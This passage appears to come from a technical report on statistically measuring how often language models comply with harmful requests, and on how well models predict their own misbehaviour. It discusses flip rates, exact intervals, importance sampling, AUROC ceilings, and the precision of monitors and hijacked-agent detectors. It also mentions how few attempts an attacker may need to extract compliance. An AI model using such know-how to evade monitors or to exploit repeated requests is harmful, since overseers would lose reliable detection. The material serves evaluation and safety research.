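Larsen measured how much models' compliance with a harmful request varies from run to run. Larsen gave four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 requests from two public collections. Each model answered each request under five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flipped" if its responses did not all get the same label.

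Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped within the five runs at temperature 0 and 19.4% within the five runs at temperature 1. Across all 20 runs, the figure was 24.9%. Many of these flips were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the figure for all 20 runs fell to 11.4%.

Some flips came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave the same text all five times at temperature 0 for 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of them. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such requests. The judge ran at its provider's default temperature of 1, so its labels were also sampled randomly.

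A flip rate also depends on the number of runs. If a model misbehaves on an input 1% of the time and there are only two possible labels, the input has a 5% chance of flipping in 5 runs, 18% in 20 and 63% in 100. Part of the rise from 19.4% at temperature 1 to 24.9% overall may come from using 20 runs instead of 5. A flip rate is therefore not an estimate of the misbehaviour rate, and flip rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number of runs.

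Larsen also compared single runs of Llama 3.1 8B with the majority label of all 20 runs, using a different judge, and found that they matched for 92.5% of requests. When the temperature was fixed and the reference was the majority of five seeds, a single run matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. To agree with the majority label more than 97% of the time, Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at high temperatures and ten when the samples come from a mixture of temperatures.

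This advice suits an experimenter who wants to know what a model usually does, but not one who is looking for rare misbehaviour. If the misbehaviour rate is 1%, a single run matches the majority verdict 99% of the time, but ten runs contain no misbehaviour 90% of the time. In the example set, even group C has a rate of only 30%, so the correct majority verdict is "safe" for all 10,000 inputs. More sampling makes that verdict more certain, and a model that always predicted it would not misbehave would get a perfect score.

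Larsen's estimate of the danger from repeated requests has a related limitation. It covers the 454 combinations of a request and a model in which the model fully complied at least once. For half of these, an attacker would need about two attempts or fewer on average. But a request with a 1% compliance rate has an 82% chance of showing no compliance in 20 runs, so most such requests are missing from the 454, and the estimate describes the requests that are easiest to exploit.

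*Evaluating Reliability Gaps* instead recommends fewer samples at higher temperatures, with 100 runs per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The reasoning is that failures show up sooner when the output varies more. The two recommendations conflict because one is for settling a majority verdict, which takes more runs as responses become more mixed, and the other is for finding a failure, which takes fewer runs as failures become more common. However, the failure rate measured in the paper rose only from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. If individual prompts follow the same pattern, this justifies cutting the number of runs by about a quarter rather than the recommended four-fifths.

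### Counting rare events

If the model misbehaves in *k* of *n* independent runs on an input, the measured rate is *k*/*n*. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a misbehaviour rate of 2% and 100 runs, the standard error of the measured rate is 1.4 percentage points. For a rate of 0.1% and 1,000 runs, it is 0.1 points, as large as the rate itself. When the rate *p* is small, the standard error over *n* runs, as a fraction of the rate, is about 1/√(*np*), so precision depends on the expected number of misbehaviours, *np*. A standard error of a tenth of the rate requires about 100 expected misbehaviours.

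| True rate | Chance that 10 runs show no misbehaviour | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing any | Runs needed for a standard error of a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 2% | 82% | 149 | 4,900 |
| 30% | 3% | 9 | 234 |

Experimenters often calculate a 95% confidence interval as the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using the measured rate in place of *p* in the formula. This works badly for rare events. One misbehaviour in 100 runs gives an interval from −1% to 3%, and no misbehaviour gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the input is certain to be safe.

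An *exact interval* (also called a Clopper–Pearson interval) avoids both problems by using the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the rate at which *k* or fewer misbehaviours would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which *k* or more would. For one misbehaviour in 100 runs, the exact interval is 0.03% to 5.4%. This includes the rates of both group A and group B in the example set, so the result could have come from either. Even for 10 misbehaviours in 10,000 runs, the interval is 0.05% to 0.18%.

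When no run shows misbehaviour, a simple approximation gives an upper limit. The probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of *n* runs shows misbehaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, an approximation called the *rule of three*. The limit is about 0.1% after 3,000 clean runs and 1% after 300. After 10 it is 26%, though the approximation gives 30%. The two-sided exact 95% interval has a higher upper limit, about 3.7/*n*, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at that end.

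The limit applies to one input under one setting. Establishing it for every input in the example set would take 30 million runs. The attempt would often fail for inputs in group A, where the true rate is 0.1% and 3,000 runs contain three misbehaviours on average. With 100 runs per input, about 119 of the 900 inputs in group B would show no misbehaviour, while about 857 of the 9,000 in group A would show some. Ranking inputs by measured rate would put those 857 above the 119, although their true rates are one-twentieth as high.

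All these formulas assume independent runs. Broadwater notes that shared server conditions may make responses resemble one another, which would make the true uncertainty larger than the formulas give.

### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per request and found many harmful answers that a single run had missed, but most of the samples were harmless and provided little information. *Importance sampling* wastes fewer samples by drawing outputs from a *proposal* model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the difference between the two models. The proposal model in this study was a version of the tested model altered to be less safe.

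The correction gives each output a weight equal to its probability under the tested model *M* divided by its probability under the proposal *Q*. With *k* outputs *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>k</sub>* drawn from *Q*, the estimate is

*p̂*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [*M*(*y<sub>i</sub>*|*x*)/*Q*(*y<sub>i</sub>*|*x*)] *h*(*y<sub>i</sub>*; *x*),

where *h* is the judge's verdict as before. The estimate is correct on average because *Q* cancels out. An output appears with probability *Q* and counts in proportion to *M*/*Q*, so its average contribution is *M* times the verdict, the same as in direct sampling. The proposal must be able to produce every harmful output that the tested model can produce, or the estimate will leave some out.

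Suppose the tested model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs, always with the same output, and the proposal produces that output half the time. Each draw of that output then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 of 100 draws from the proposal will be that output, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.1%. The standard error is 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the rate. Direct sampling would need 99,900 runs for the same precision.

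The savings in samples are much smaller in practice, because a model can misbehave in many different words. If the proposal tends to produce harmful answers that the tested model would hardly ever give, most of the weights are close to zero. An occasional sampled answer that the tested model is more likely to give then gets a very large weight, and the estimate jumps.

Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 proposal samples with rates measured from 10,000 direct samples, and the two agreed closely for most requests. Overall, importance sampling matched the direct measurements with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. They also tested it on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), with 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling helped most where the behaviour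 was rarest.

The comparison left out requests for which all 10,000 direct samples were harmless, so it provides little evidence about the lowest estimates. The paper estimates Phi-4's rate on one request at about five in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling. The paraphrases with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner under direct sampling, which supports those estimates. The method as tested also requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only through a company's servers.

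### The noise ceiling on correlation

A common way to score numerical predictions is to correlate them with measured rates across inputs. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. When the measured rates contain sampling error, even a perfect predictor cannot reach 1, and the best score it can reach is called the *noise ceiling*.

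The ceiling follows from two kinds of variation. True rates differ between inputs, with variance Var(*p*). Each measured rate also has a sampling error, with variance *p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*))/*n*. The error is unrelated to the true rate on average, so measured rates have a total variance of Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/*n*, where the average E is over inputs. The covariance between the true and measured rates is just Var(*p*). Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

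ceiling = √( Var(*p*) / (Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/*n*) ).

For the example set, Var(*p*) is 0.000904 and E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is 0.00476. The table gives the exact predictor's score, which is the ceiling, and the score of the peer, which cannot distinguish group B from group C.

| Samples per input | Exact | Peer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| No sampling error | 1.00 | 0.47 |

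A predictor with complete self-knowledge has a correlation of 0.40 with one sample per input, while the peer has a correlation of 0.46 with 100 samples per input. Comparing these figures across experiments would wrongly suggest that the peer is the better predictor. Within one experiment, where both are scored against the same measurements, the predictor with complete self-knowledge scores higher.

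The ceiling also depends on which inputs are in the set. Without the 100 inputs in group C, it would be 0.10 with one sample per input, 0.32 with 10 and 0.73 with 100. Most of the variation in true rates comes from that 1% of inputs, so removing them leaves little variation to predict.

Sampling the prediction also adds noise. Suppose a model is asked whether it would misbehave on an input, and its probability of answering "yes" exactly equals its misbehaviour rate on that input. If the experimenter asks once and runs the model once per input, the correlation between answers and outcomes is only 0.16, because the ceiling applies to both the answers and the outcomes (0.40 × 0.40). With ten answers and one run per input it is 0.32, and with ten of each it is 0.66. A single question per input would therefore make the model look almost unable to predict its misbehaviour, even though its "yes"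 probabilities are exactly right. Reading the probability of the "yes" token directly removes this source of noise. Asking at temperature 0 doesn't solve the problem, since it turns every "yes" probability below 50% into a "no".

In a real experiment the true rates are unknown, but the experimenter can estimate the ceiling by measuring every input in two separate rounds of *n* samples each and correlating the results. That correlation estimates the square of the ceiling for *n* samples. On the example set with one sample per round, it would be about 0.16, which gives a ceiling of 0.40. Dividing a predictor's observed correlation by the ceiling estimates its correlation with the true rates. For the peer this gives 0.19/0.40, or about 0.47, which matches the true value. The division magnifies any error, so the corrected figure is very uncertain when the ceiling is low. This method requires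 at least two runs per input.

Correlation is also a weak score because it ignores overall scale. The alarmist's predictions correlate at 0.86 with the true rates, even though they imply 14 times too much misbehaviour.

### More inputs or more samples per input

An experimenter with a fixed number of runs can spread them over many inputs or concentrate them on a few. For estimating the average misbehaviour rate, more inputs are always better. If *N* inputs get *n* runs each, the variance of the estimated average is

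Var(*p*)/*N* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*Nn*).

The total number of runs, *Nn*, is fixed, so the last term stays the same however the experimenter divides the runs, while the first shrinks as *N* grows. Suppose the experimenter has 10,000 runs and draws inputs from a large population with the same mix as the example set, where the average rate is 0.57%.

| Inputs × runs per input | Standard error of the average rate | Ceiling on correlation | Expected inputs from group C |
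|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 0.08 points | 0.40 | 100 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 0.12 points | 0.81 | 10 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.31 points | 0.97 | 1 |

Scoring self-predictions requires a compromise between the number of inputs and the number of runs per input. With 100 inputs and 100 runs each, the ceiling is high, but there is a 37% chance that no input comes from group C, so the result depends on whether the sample happens to include a dangerous input. With 1,000 inputs and 10 runs each, the ceiling is still 0.81, the experimenter can estimate it, and the sample contains about ten dangerous inputs for the model to recognise.

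Messing's results on the general-knowledge test agree with the formula for averages. Asking each question three times in a single wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from using new questions and, once those ran out, new wordings. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge mattered more than either. Using three judges and three versions of the judge's instructions cut the standard error by 49% but required 9 times as many judgements. Adding two more versions and running everything eight times cut it by only another 5% and required 120 times as many judgements as the original setup.

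Wang found repeated sampling more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel out, and most of the remaining noise usually comes from sampling. Averaging several answers per question then makes much smaller differences between the models detectable. Repeated sampling may also help when comparing a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions, because both are scored on the same inputs and outcomes. However, Wang's data come only from tests of correctness.

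The experimenter can also work in two stages, running every input a few times and then using the remaining runs on those that look dangerous. The first results tend to overstate the misbehaviour rates of the selected inputs. On the example set, one run per input produces 57 misbehaviours on average, and each of those inputs has a measured rate of 100%. If the experimenter runs the same 57 inputs again, the model will misbehave on only about 9, a rate of 16%. The final estimates for the selected inputs should therefore use only the later runs. The experimenter should also rerun a random sample of the unselected inputs, because the unselected inputs include about 70 of the 100 in group C.

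## AUROC when misbehaviour is a matter of chance

A developer deciding which logged inputs to rerun needs the model to rank them in roughly the right order. AUROC measures how well the model does this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A predictor that ranks every positive above every negative has an AUROC of 1, and one that gives every input the same score has an AUROC of 0.5. When the labels depend on chance, even a model that predicts all its misbehaviour rates exactly can have an AUROC well below 1.

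### The ROC curve

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a term from signal detection theory. To draw the curve, the experimenter picks a threshold and flags every input whose predicted rate is at or above it. The *hit rate* is the share of positive inputs that are flagged, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of negative inputs that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold.

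The exact predictor outputs only three different rates on the example set, so its ROC curve has few points. The points below use single-sample labels and expected counts.

| Flagged inputs | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Group C | 30/57 = 52.6% | 70/9,943 = 0.7% |
| Groups B and C | 48/57 = 84.2% | 952/9,943 = 9.6% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Straight lines join the points, and the area underneath is 0.895. Comparing pairs of inputs gives the same number. Li and Engelhard (2026), in *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)*, state the rule for a predictor *s*, a random positive *x*<sup>+</sup> and a random negative *x*<sup>−</sup> as

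AUROC = P(*s*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) > *s*(*x*<sup>−</sup>)) + ½ P(*s*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) = *s*(*x*<sup>−</sup>)).

A bare yes/no answer gives a single point between the two corners of the graph, and the area under the two lines that meet there is

(hit rate + 1 − false alarm rate)/2.

This makes the score depend heavily on when the model chooses to say "yes". Suppose a model knows all its rates exactly. If it says "yes" for group C only, its AUROC is 0.760. If it says "yes" for groups B and C, it gets 0.873. If it says "yes" only when misbehaviour is more likely than not, it never says "yes" and gets 0.5. If it answers as though it had played through one run, and the experimenter asks once per input, it says "yes" on 16.4% of the positives and 0.5% of the negatives, for an AUROC of 0.58. The model has the same self-knowledge in all four cases, so an AUROC from yes/no answers is not comparable with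 one from stated percentages. (Signal detection theory has a related measure, d′, which tries to correct for a tendency to say "yes" or "no".)

### What AUROC ignores

AUROC uses only the order of the scores. *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* (Cook, 2007) describes a medical model that assigns 0.52 to everyone who falls ill and 0.51 to everyone who does not. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, although the probabilities are useless to a patient. Likewise, the alarmist on the example set scores 0.895, the same as the exact predictor, although it forecasts 14 times too much misbehaviour. Conversely, a predictor that always states the base rate has perfectly accurate probabilities on average but cannot tell higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones, as Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*. Its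 AUROC would be 0.5, the same as the denier's.

AUROC also doesn't depend on the proportion of positives in the set. If the experimenter keeps all 57 positives and a random tenth of the negatives, the hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same on average, and so does AUROC. Wray, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling*, count this as an advantage because it lets researchers study a rare disease with equal numbers of patients and healthy people. For rare misbehaviour it can be misleading, because a false alarm rate that looks low can still produce far more false alarms than hits. On the example set, a rate of 9.6% means 952 false alarms for 48 hits, a precision of 4.8%.

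### Deriving the ceiling

Take two inputs *i* and *j* with misbehaviour rates *p<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>j</sub>*, and run the model once on each. The pair counts towards AUROC only if one input comes out positive and the other negative. Input *i* is the positive one with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*), and input *j* is with probability *p<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). A predictor has to place one above the other before it sees the outcome. The advantage of placing *i* on top is

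*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*) − *p<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) = *p<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>j</sub>*,

so the best choice is always the input with the higher rate. No predictor can therefore do better, on average, than one that ranks inputs by their true rates. Over a large set, that predictor's AUROC is

ceiling = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*) *w<sub>ij</sub>* / Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*),

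where both sums run over all ordered pairs of different inputs, and *w<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if *p<sub>i</sub>* is greater than *p<sub>j</sub>*, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise.

On the example set, 52.6% of positives come from group C. They beat or tie with nearly every negative and average 0.996. The 31.6% from group B average 0.949. The remaining 15.8% come from group A, where the predictor has no basis for predicting them. They tie with the negatives in group A, lose to all the others and average 0.452. The weighted average, which is the AUROC, is 0.895.

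If every input has the same rate of misbehaviour, every pair of inputs is tied and the AUROC ceiling is 0.5. A model that misbehaves on 0.57% of runs whatever the input, and predicts that rate exactly, gets the same AUROC as a model that has no information about its own behaviour. In this case, a score of 0.5 is not evidence that the model lacks self-knowledge, because the inputs do not differ in risk.

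### Population risk distributions in medicine

Medical statisticians have long dealt with this problem. They usually call AUROC the c-statistic, and they distinguish diagnosis, where the patient already has the disease or does not, from prediction of a future illness. The UCSF textbook chapter *Risk Predictions* gives the highest obtainable AUROC as 1 for diagnosis and "almost always <1" for prediction, because chance events after the test still affect who becomes ill. For a language model, threshold labels resemble diagnosis because an input's misbehaviour rate is already fixed when the model makes its prediction, whereas single-sample labels resemble the prediction of a future illness.

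The ceiling in medicine depends on the *population risk distribution*, or how many people have each level of risk. Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, derives the ROC curve from this distribution. If *f*(*r*) is the density of people at risk *r* and *μ* is the average risk, then the density is *r f*(*r*)/*μ* among people who fall ill and (1 − *r*) *f*(*r*)/(1 − *μ*) among people who stay well. The ceiling formula above is the same calculation for a finite list of inputs. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, also use a finite list, counting each patient as a fraction *p* of a positive and 1 − *p* of a negative.

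The maximum AUROC can vary widely with the spread of risks. Cook reports a maximum of 0.83 when risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For two populations with more realistic risks, the maximum is 0.89 (average risk 2.5%, with the top 1% of people above 23%) and 0.76 (average 10%, top 1% above 40%). When the average is 10% and risks vary little, it is 0.63. *Risk prediction for individual patients and the pitfalls of selecting an optimal prediction model* (2026) gives 0.67 for risks that follow a bell curve and 0.93 for risks concentrated near the two extremes.

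The AUROC ceiling also depends on the average risk. AUROC is insensitive to the base rate in the sense that discarding negatives at random doesn't change the score, because each remaining input keeps the same rate of misbehaviour. Changing those rates can change the ceiling. Stern compares two populations whose risks are spread evenly over a range of two percentage points. The ceiling is 0.668 when the range is 0% to 2%, because one person can have many times the risk of another. It falls to 0.507 when the range is 49% to 51%, because everyone's risk is nearly the same.

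For rare events, the AUROC ceiling depends far more on the ratios between rates than on the differences. Dividing every rate in the example set by ten would cut the base rate from 0.57% to 0.057% but lower the ceiling only from 0.895 to 0.893. So AUROC can be high even when misbehaviour is rare, provided that the model is much more likely to misbehave on some inputs than on others.

Stern (2023), in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, offers a rule of thumb,

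ceiling ≈ ½ + 0.28 SD/(*μ*(1 − *μ*)),

where SD is the standard deviation of the risks. It works for several smooth distributions up to a ceiling of about 0.75. It fails badly on the example set, where it gives 1.99, because a few inputs have rates far above the rest. Stern also proposes replacing AUROC with the *coefficient of discrimination*, the average risk of people who fall ill minus that of people who stay well. This equals SD²/(*μ*(1 − *μ*)) for any distribution. For the exact predictor it is 0.16, the square of the noise ceiling on correlation with one run per input.

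The medical problem is harder in one respect, because nobody can observe a patient's true risk or repeat the same case to estimate it. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, argue that individual risk does not exist, because it depends on which group of similar people the patient is compared with. For a language model, the rate of misbehaviour on a given input is well defined, and the experimenter can estimate it by running that input repeatedly.

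### The label changes the ceiling

The ceiling formula works for any label if *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that input *i* gets a positive label. The same predictions get quite different scores under different labels.

| Label | Exact and alarmist | Peer | Denier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sample | 0.895 | 0.873 | 0.500 |
| Any-in-100 | 0.747 | 0.746 | 0.500 |
| Rate above 10% | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.500 |
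| Rate above 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Any-in-100 labels lower the highest achievable AUROC because nearly half the positives come from group A, where chance alone determines which inputs are positive. With these labels, AUROC also doesn't distinguish the exact predictor from the peer, because nearly every input in groups B and C is positive.

More runs per input lower the exact predictor's AUROC, from 0.845 with any-in-10 labels to 0.575 with any-in-1,000 labels. An experimenter who kept sampling and relabelled each input whenever misbehaviour appeared would see the AUROC fall, and might conclude that the model knew less about itself than the first results suggested. Correlation with measured rates rises with more runs, because they reduce the noise in those rates.

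A perfect score is possible with threshold labels, because they depend only on the true rate. The threshold determines which distinctions count. At a threshold of 1%, the peer gets a perfect score because the label puts groups B and C together, as the peer does. At 10%, the label separates them, so the peer loses points.

### Easy inputs

With single-sample labels, the AUROCs of the exact predictor and the peer differ by only 0.022, even though the peer cannot distinguish group B from group C. The difference is small because about 90% of the negatives come from group A, and both predictors handle those equally well. They differ only on pairs with one input from group B and one from group C, which make up about 5% of all pairs.

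Removing group A changes the picture.

| Inputs | Exact | Peer |
|---|---|---|
| Groups A, B and C | 0.895 | 0.873 |
| Groups B and C only | 0.776 | 0.500 |

Without the easy inputs, the peer does no better than guessing, and the exact predictor's score also falls because the remaining rates vary less. Adding easy inputs raises both scores, even though the predictions for the dangerous inputs stay the same. With 90,000 more inputs that never lead to misbehaviour and that both predictors identify as harmless, the exact predictor would score 0.990 and the peer 0.987.

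Sadatsafavi and colleagues isolate the effect of a narrower range of cases. They built a model on an invented population to predict disease risk from a single characteristic, and its AUROC there was 0.740. In a second population, where the characteristic varied half as much, the model's probabilities were still exactly right, but its AUROC fell to 0.641. In a third population, the characteristic varied as much as in the first but had a weaker link to the disease, so the model's predictions were too extreme. The AUROC was again 0.641, so the same drop can come from a narrower range of cases or from a fault in the model.

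A useful improvement can also produce only a small gain in AUROC. In data on nearly 27,000 women, Cook found that adding HDL cholesterol to a model of cardiovascular risk raised the AUROC only from 0.77 to 0.78. But about a third of the women whom the old model placed at intermediate risk changed risk category. Across the whole study, 1,920 women changed category, and the new estimate was closer to the observed risk for all but 6.

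An AUROC for self-prediction is hard to interpret without a description of the inputs. If a test mixes obviously harmless questions with obviously harmful demands, a model may score highly just by telling the two apart, which a keyword filter could largely do. An experimenter can report the score separately for the inputs that a simple filter flags as suspicious. If the choice of those inputs depends on the outcomes being scored, the selection will distort the result.

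### Dividing by the ceiling

An obvious correction is to divide the observed AUROC by the ceiling. The peer would get 0.873/0.895, or 98%. But the denier would get 0.500/0.895, or 56%, for knowing nothing. It is better to measure both figures from 0.5:

(AUROC − 0.5)/(ceiling − 0.5).

The denier then gets 0% and the peer 94%, so errors in the peer's predictions account for little of the gap between its uncorrected AUROC and 1. The correction does not solve the problem of easy inputs, because the peer's corrected score is still 94% with group A and 0% without it. When every input has the same rate, the denominator is zero and the correction is undefined.

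The corrected figure can also overstate how much of the available information a predictor has. Wray and colleagues separate how well a DNA test predicts a person's genetic risk from how well that risk predicts the disease, two things that a plain AUROC combines. By their estimates, a perfect test of genetic risk would reach an AUROC of 0.79 for bladder cancer and almost 1 for Crohn's disease. To reach 0.75, a test would have to capture 74% of the genetic variation in risk for bladder cancer but only 10% for Crohn's disease. The correction above would give about 86% and 50%, which puts the two tests in the right order but greatly overstates how much of the genetic variation the Crohn's test captures.

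An AUROC may be more informative when reported beside its ceiling and the score of a partial predictor. In *Genomic Prediction for Tuberculosis Resistance in Dairy Cattle*, Tsairidou, Woolliams and colleagues (2014) compared an AUROC of 0.58 in 1,151 cows with the values expected from a perfect genetic predictor and from one that captured half the genetic variation.

For a language model, the experimenter has to estimate the ceiling from measured rates. Putting these rates straight into the formula gives too high a ceiling, because chance makes measured rates vary more across inputs than the true rates do. With one run per input, every measured rate is 0% or 100%, so the formula gives a ceiling of 1 whatever the true ceiling is. On the example set, where the true ceiling is 0.895, the formula gives about 0.99 with ten runs per input and about 0.97 with 100.

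A second round of runs gives a lower limit on the ceiling. The experimenter ranks the inputs by their measured rates in the first round and scores that ranking against the individual runs of the second. No ranking can score above the ceiling on average. The score is about 0.77 with ten runs per input in each round and about 0.87 with 100. Even two rounds of 100 runs per input, or two million runs in all, would therefore place the ceiling only between 0.87 and 0.97. A statistical model of how the rates are distributed could narrow the range, but the result would depend on the model's assumptions.

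Sadatsafavi and colleagues put the predicted rates into the formula, so they don't need the true ones. The result is the AUROC the predictor should get if its probabilities are right, and a clear mismatch with the observed score shows that they are wrong. The alarmist's predictions imply an AUROC of 0.69, far from the 0.895 it gets. A match does not prove that the predictor knows every true rate. The peer's predictions imply 0.873, which is what it gets, because its probabilities are correct for the groups it can distinguish.

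### Weighting inputs by their measured rates

An experimenter who has several runs per input does not need to reduce them to one label. An input with a measured misbehaviour rate of 30% can count as 0.3 of a positive and 0.7 of a negative. This is the same as treating every run as a separate case and giving all runs on an input the same score.

Weighting makes the result steadier. With one run on each of the 10,000 inputs, the exact predictor's AUROC varies from pass to pass with a standard deviation of about 0.025. With ten runs per input and weighting, the standard deviation falls to about 0.008. With one run on each of 1,000 inputs, it would be about 0.08, enough for a predictor to beat the ceiling by luck. Comparisons between two predictors are more reliable than you would expect from these figures, because both predictors are scored on the same random outcomes. In a single pass over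 the full set, the gap of 0.022 between the exact predictor and the peer has a standard deviation of only about 0.003.

Medical researchers have to take such weights from a fitted model because each patient has only one outcome. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) tested this in 40 simulated hospitals with 200 patients each (*The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*). On average, the standard deviation of a hospital's AUROC fell from 0.048 to 0.023, but the estimates were biased towards the average hospital. The method overestimated a true value of 0.664 by 0.051 and underestimated a true value of 0.803 by 0.033. Weights that come from an input's own runs avoid this bias because they don't use data from other inputs.

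Weighting does not change the ceiling that chance puts on the score, however many runs the experimenter adds. More runs make the measurement more precise, but the exact predictor's score settles at 0.895 because the score still compares a run that misbehaved with one that did not, and some of the runs that misbehaved come from group A.

The experimenter can raise the ceiling only by using the runs to define a different label. Suppose an input counts as positive when at least two of its ten runs misbehave, which approximates a threshold of 10%. The exact predictor then scores 0.990 and the peer 0.953. The same ten runs per input gave 0.895 under weighting, but AUROC now measures whether the model can recognise inputs on which it fails routinely, rather than whether it can foresee the next failure.

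## Precision when misbehaviour is rare

If a developer plans to rerun or read every input that a model flags as dangerous, they want to know the *precision* of the flags, which is the share of flagged cases that turn out positive. Unlike AUROC, precision depends on the base rate. *Recall* is another name for the hit rate.

### From hit rate to precision

Let π be the base rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate. Out of *N* cases, π*N* are positive and the predictor flags *H*π*N* of them. It also flags *F*(1 − π)*N* of the negatives. Dividing the hits by all the flags gives Bayes' rule for precision:

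precision = π*H* / (π*H* + (1 − π)*F*).

The table applies this to a predictor with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Base rate | Hits per 100,000 cases | False alarms per 100,000 cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a case is positive by *H*/*F*, which is 18 for this predictor. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds start at 1 to 999, so a flag raises them only to 18 to 999. The predictor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09% for half its flags to be correct.

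The precision a monitor needs depends on what happens after a flag. If a correct flag brings a gain *G* and a false one a loss *L*, flagging does more good than harm when precision exceeds *L*/(*L* + *G*). *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates this break-even point for a monitor that inserts a low-confidence tag into a model's reasoning when it suspects an error. With Llama 3.1 8B, the tag disrupted 13% of continuations from correct steps, so at least 56% of the monitor's flags would have to be right. In another of the paper's settings, the monitor could break even with more than 70% of its flags wrong. A developer who only reruns flagged inputs loses a little computing time on each false alarm and may accept a precision of 5%, but one who blocks them needs much higher precision.

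### Enriched test sets

A random sample of ordinary inputs contains very little misbehaviour, so experimenters usually add dangerous inputs to their test sets. This saves runs but inflates precision. If an experimenter keeps all 57 positives from the example set but only 57 randomly chosen negatives, flagging groups B and C still gives 48 hits, but false alarms fall from 952 to about 5. Precision therefore rises from 4.8% to 90%.

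In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of systems that look for compromised or anomalous behaviour in the records of AI agents. In test sets that also included normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. With equal numbers of attacked and normal sessions, the same hit and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 80%.

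Enrichment can also change which predictor looks best. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell from an agent's early, innocent-looking steps that it is heading for an unethical act. The benchmark pairs each unethical sequence with an ethical one for the same task, so half the cases are positive. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Gemma3-27B scored higher (0.839) than GPT-5.4 (0.815). At a base rate of 8%, Gemma's precision was 35% and GPT-5.4's was 100%. Gemma missed fewer unethical sequences (14% against 31%), but its F1 at that base rate would be about 0.50, against 0.82 for GPT-5.4.

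Even a base rate of 8% is probably too high for misbehaviour. *PreAct-Bench* has no figure for how often models misbehave, so it uses an estimate that 8% of user requests are malicious. At the example set's base rate of 0.57%, Gemma's precision would be about 3%.

### Reweighting to the deployment base rate

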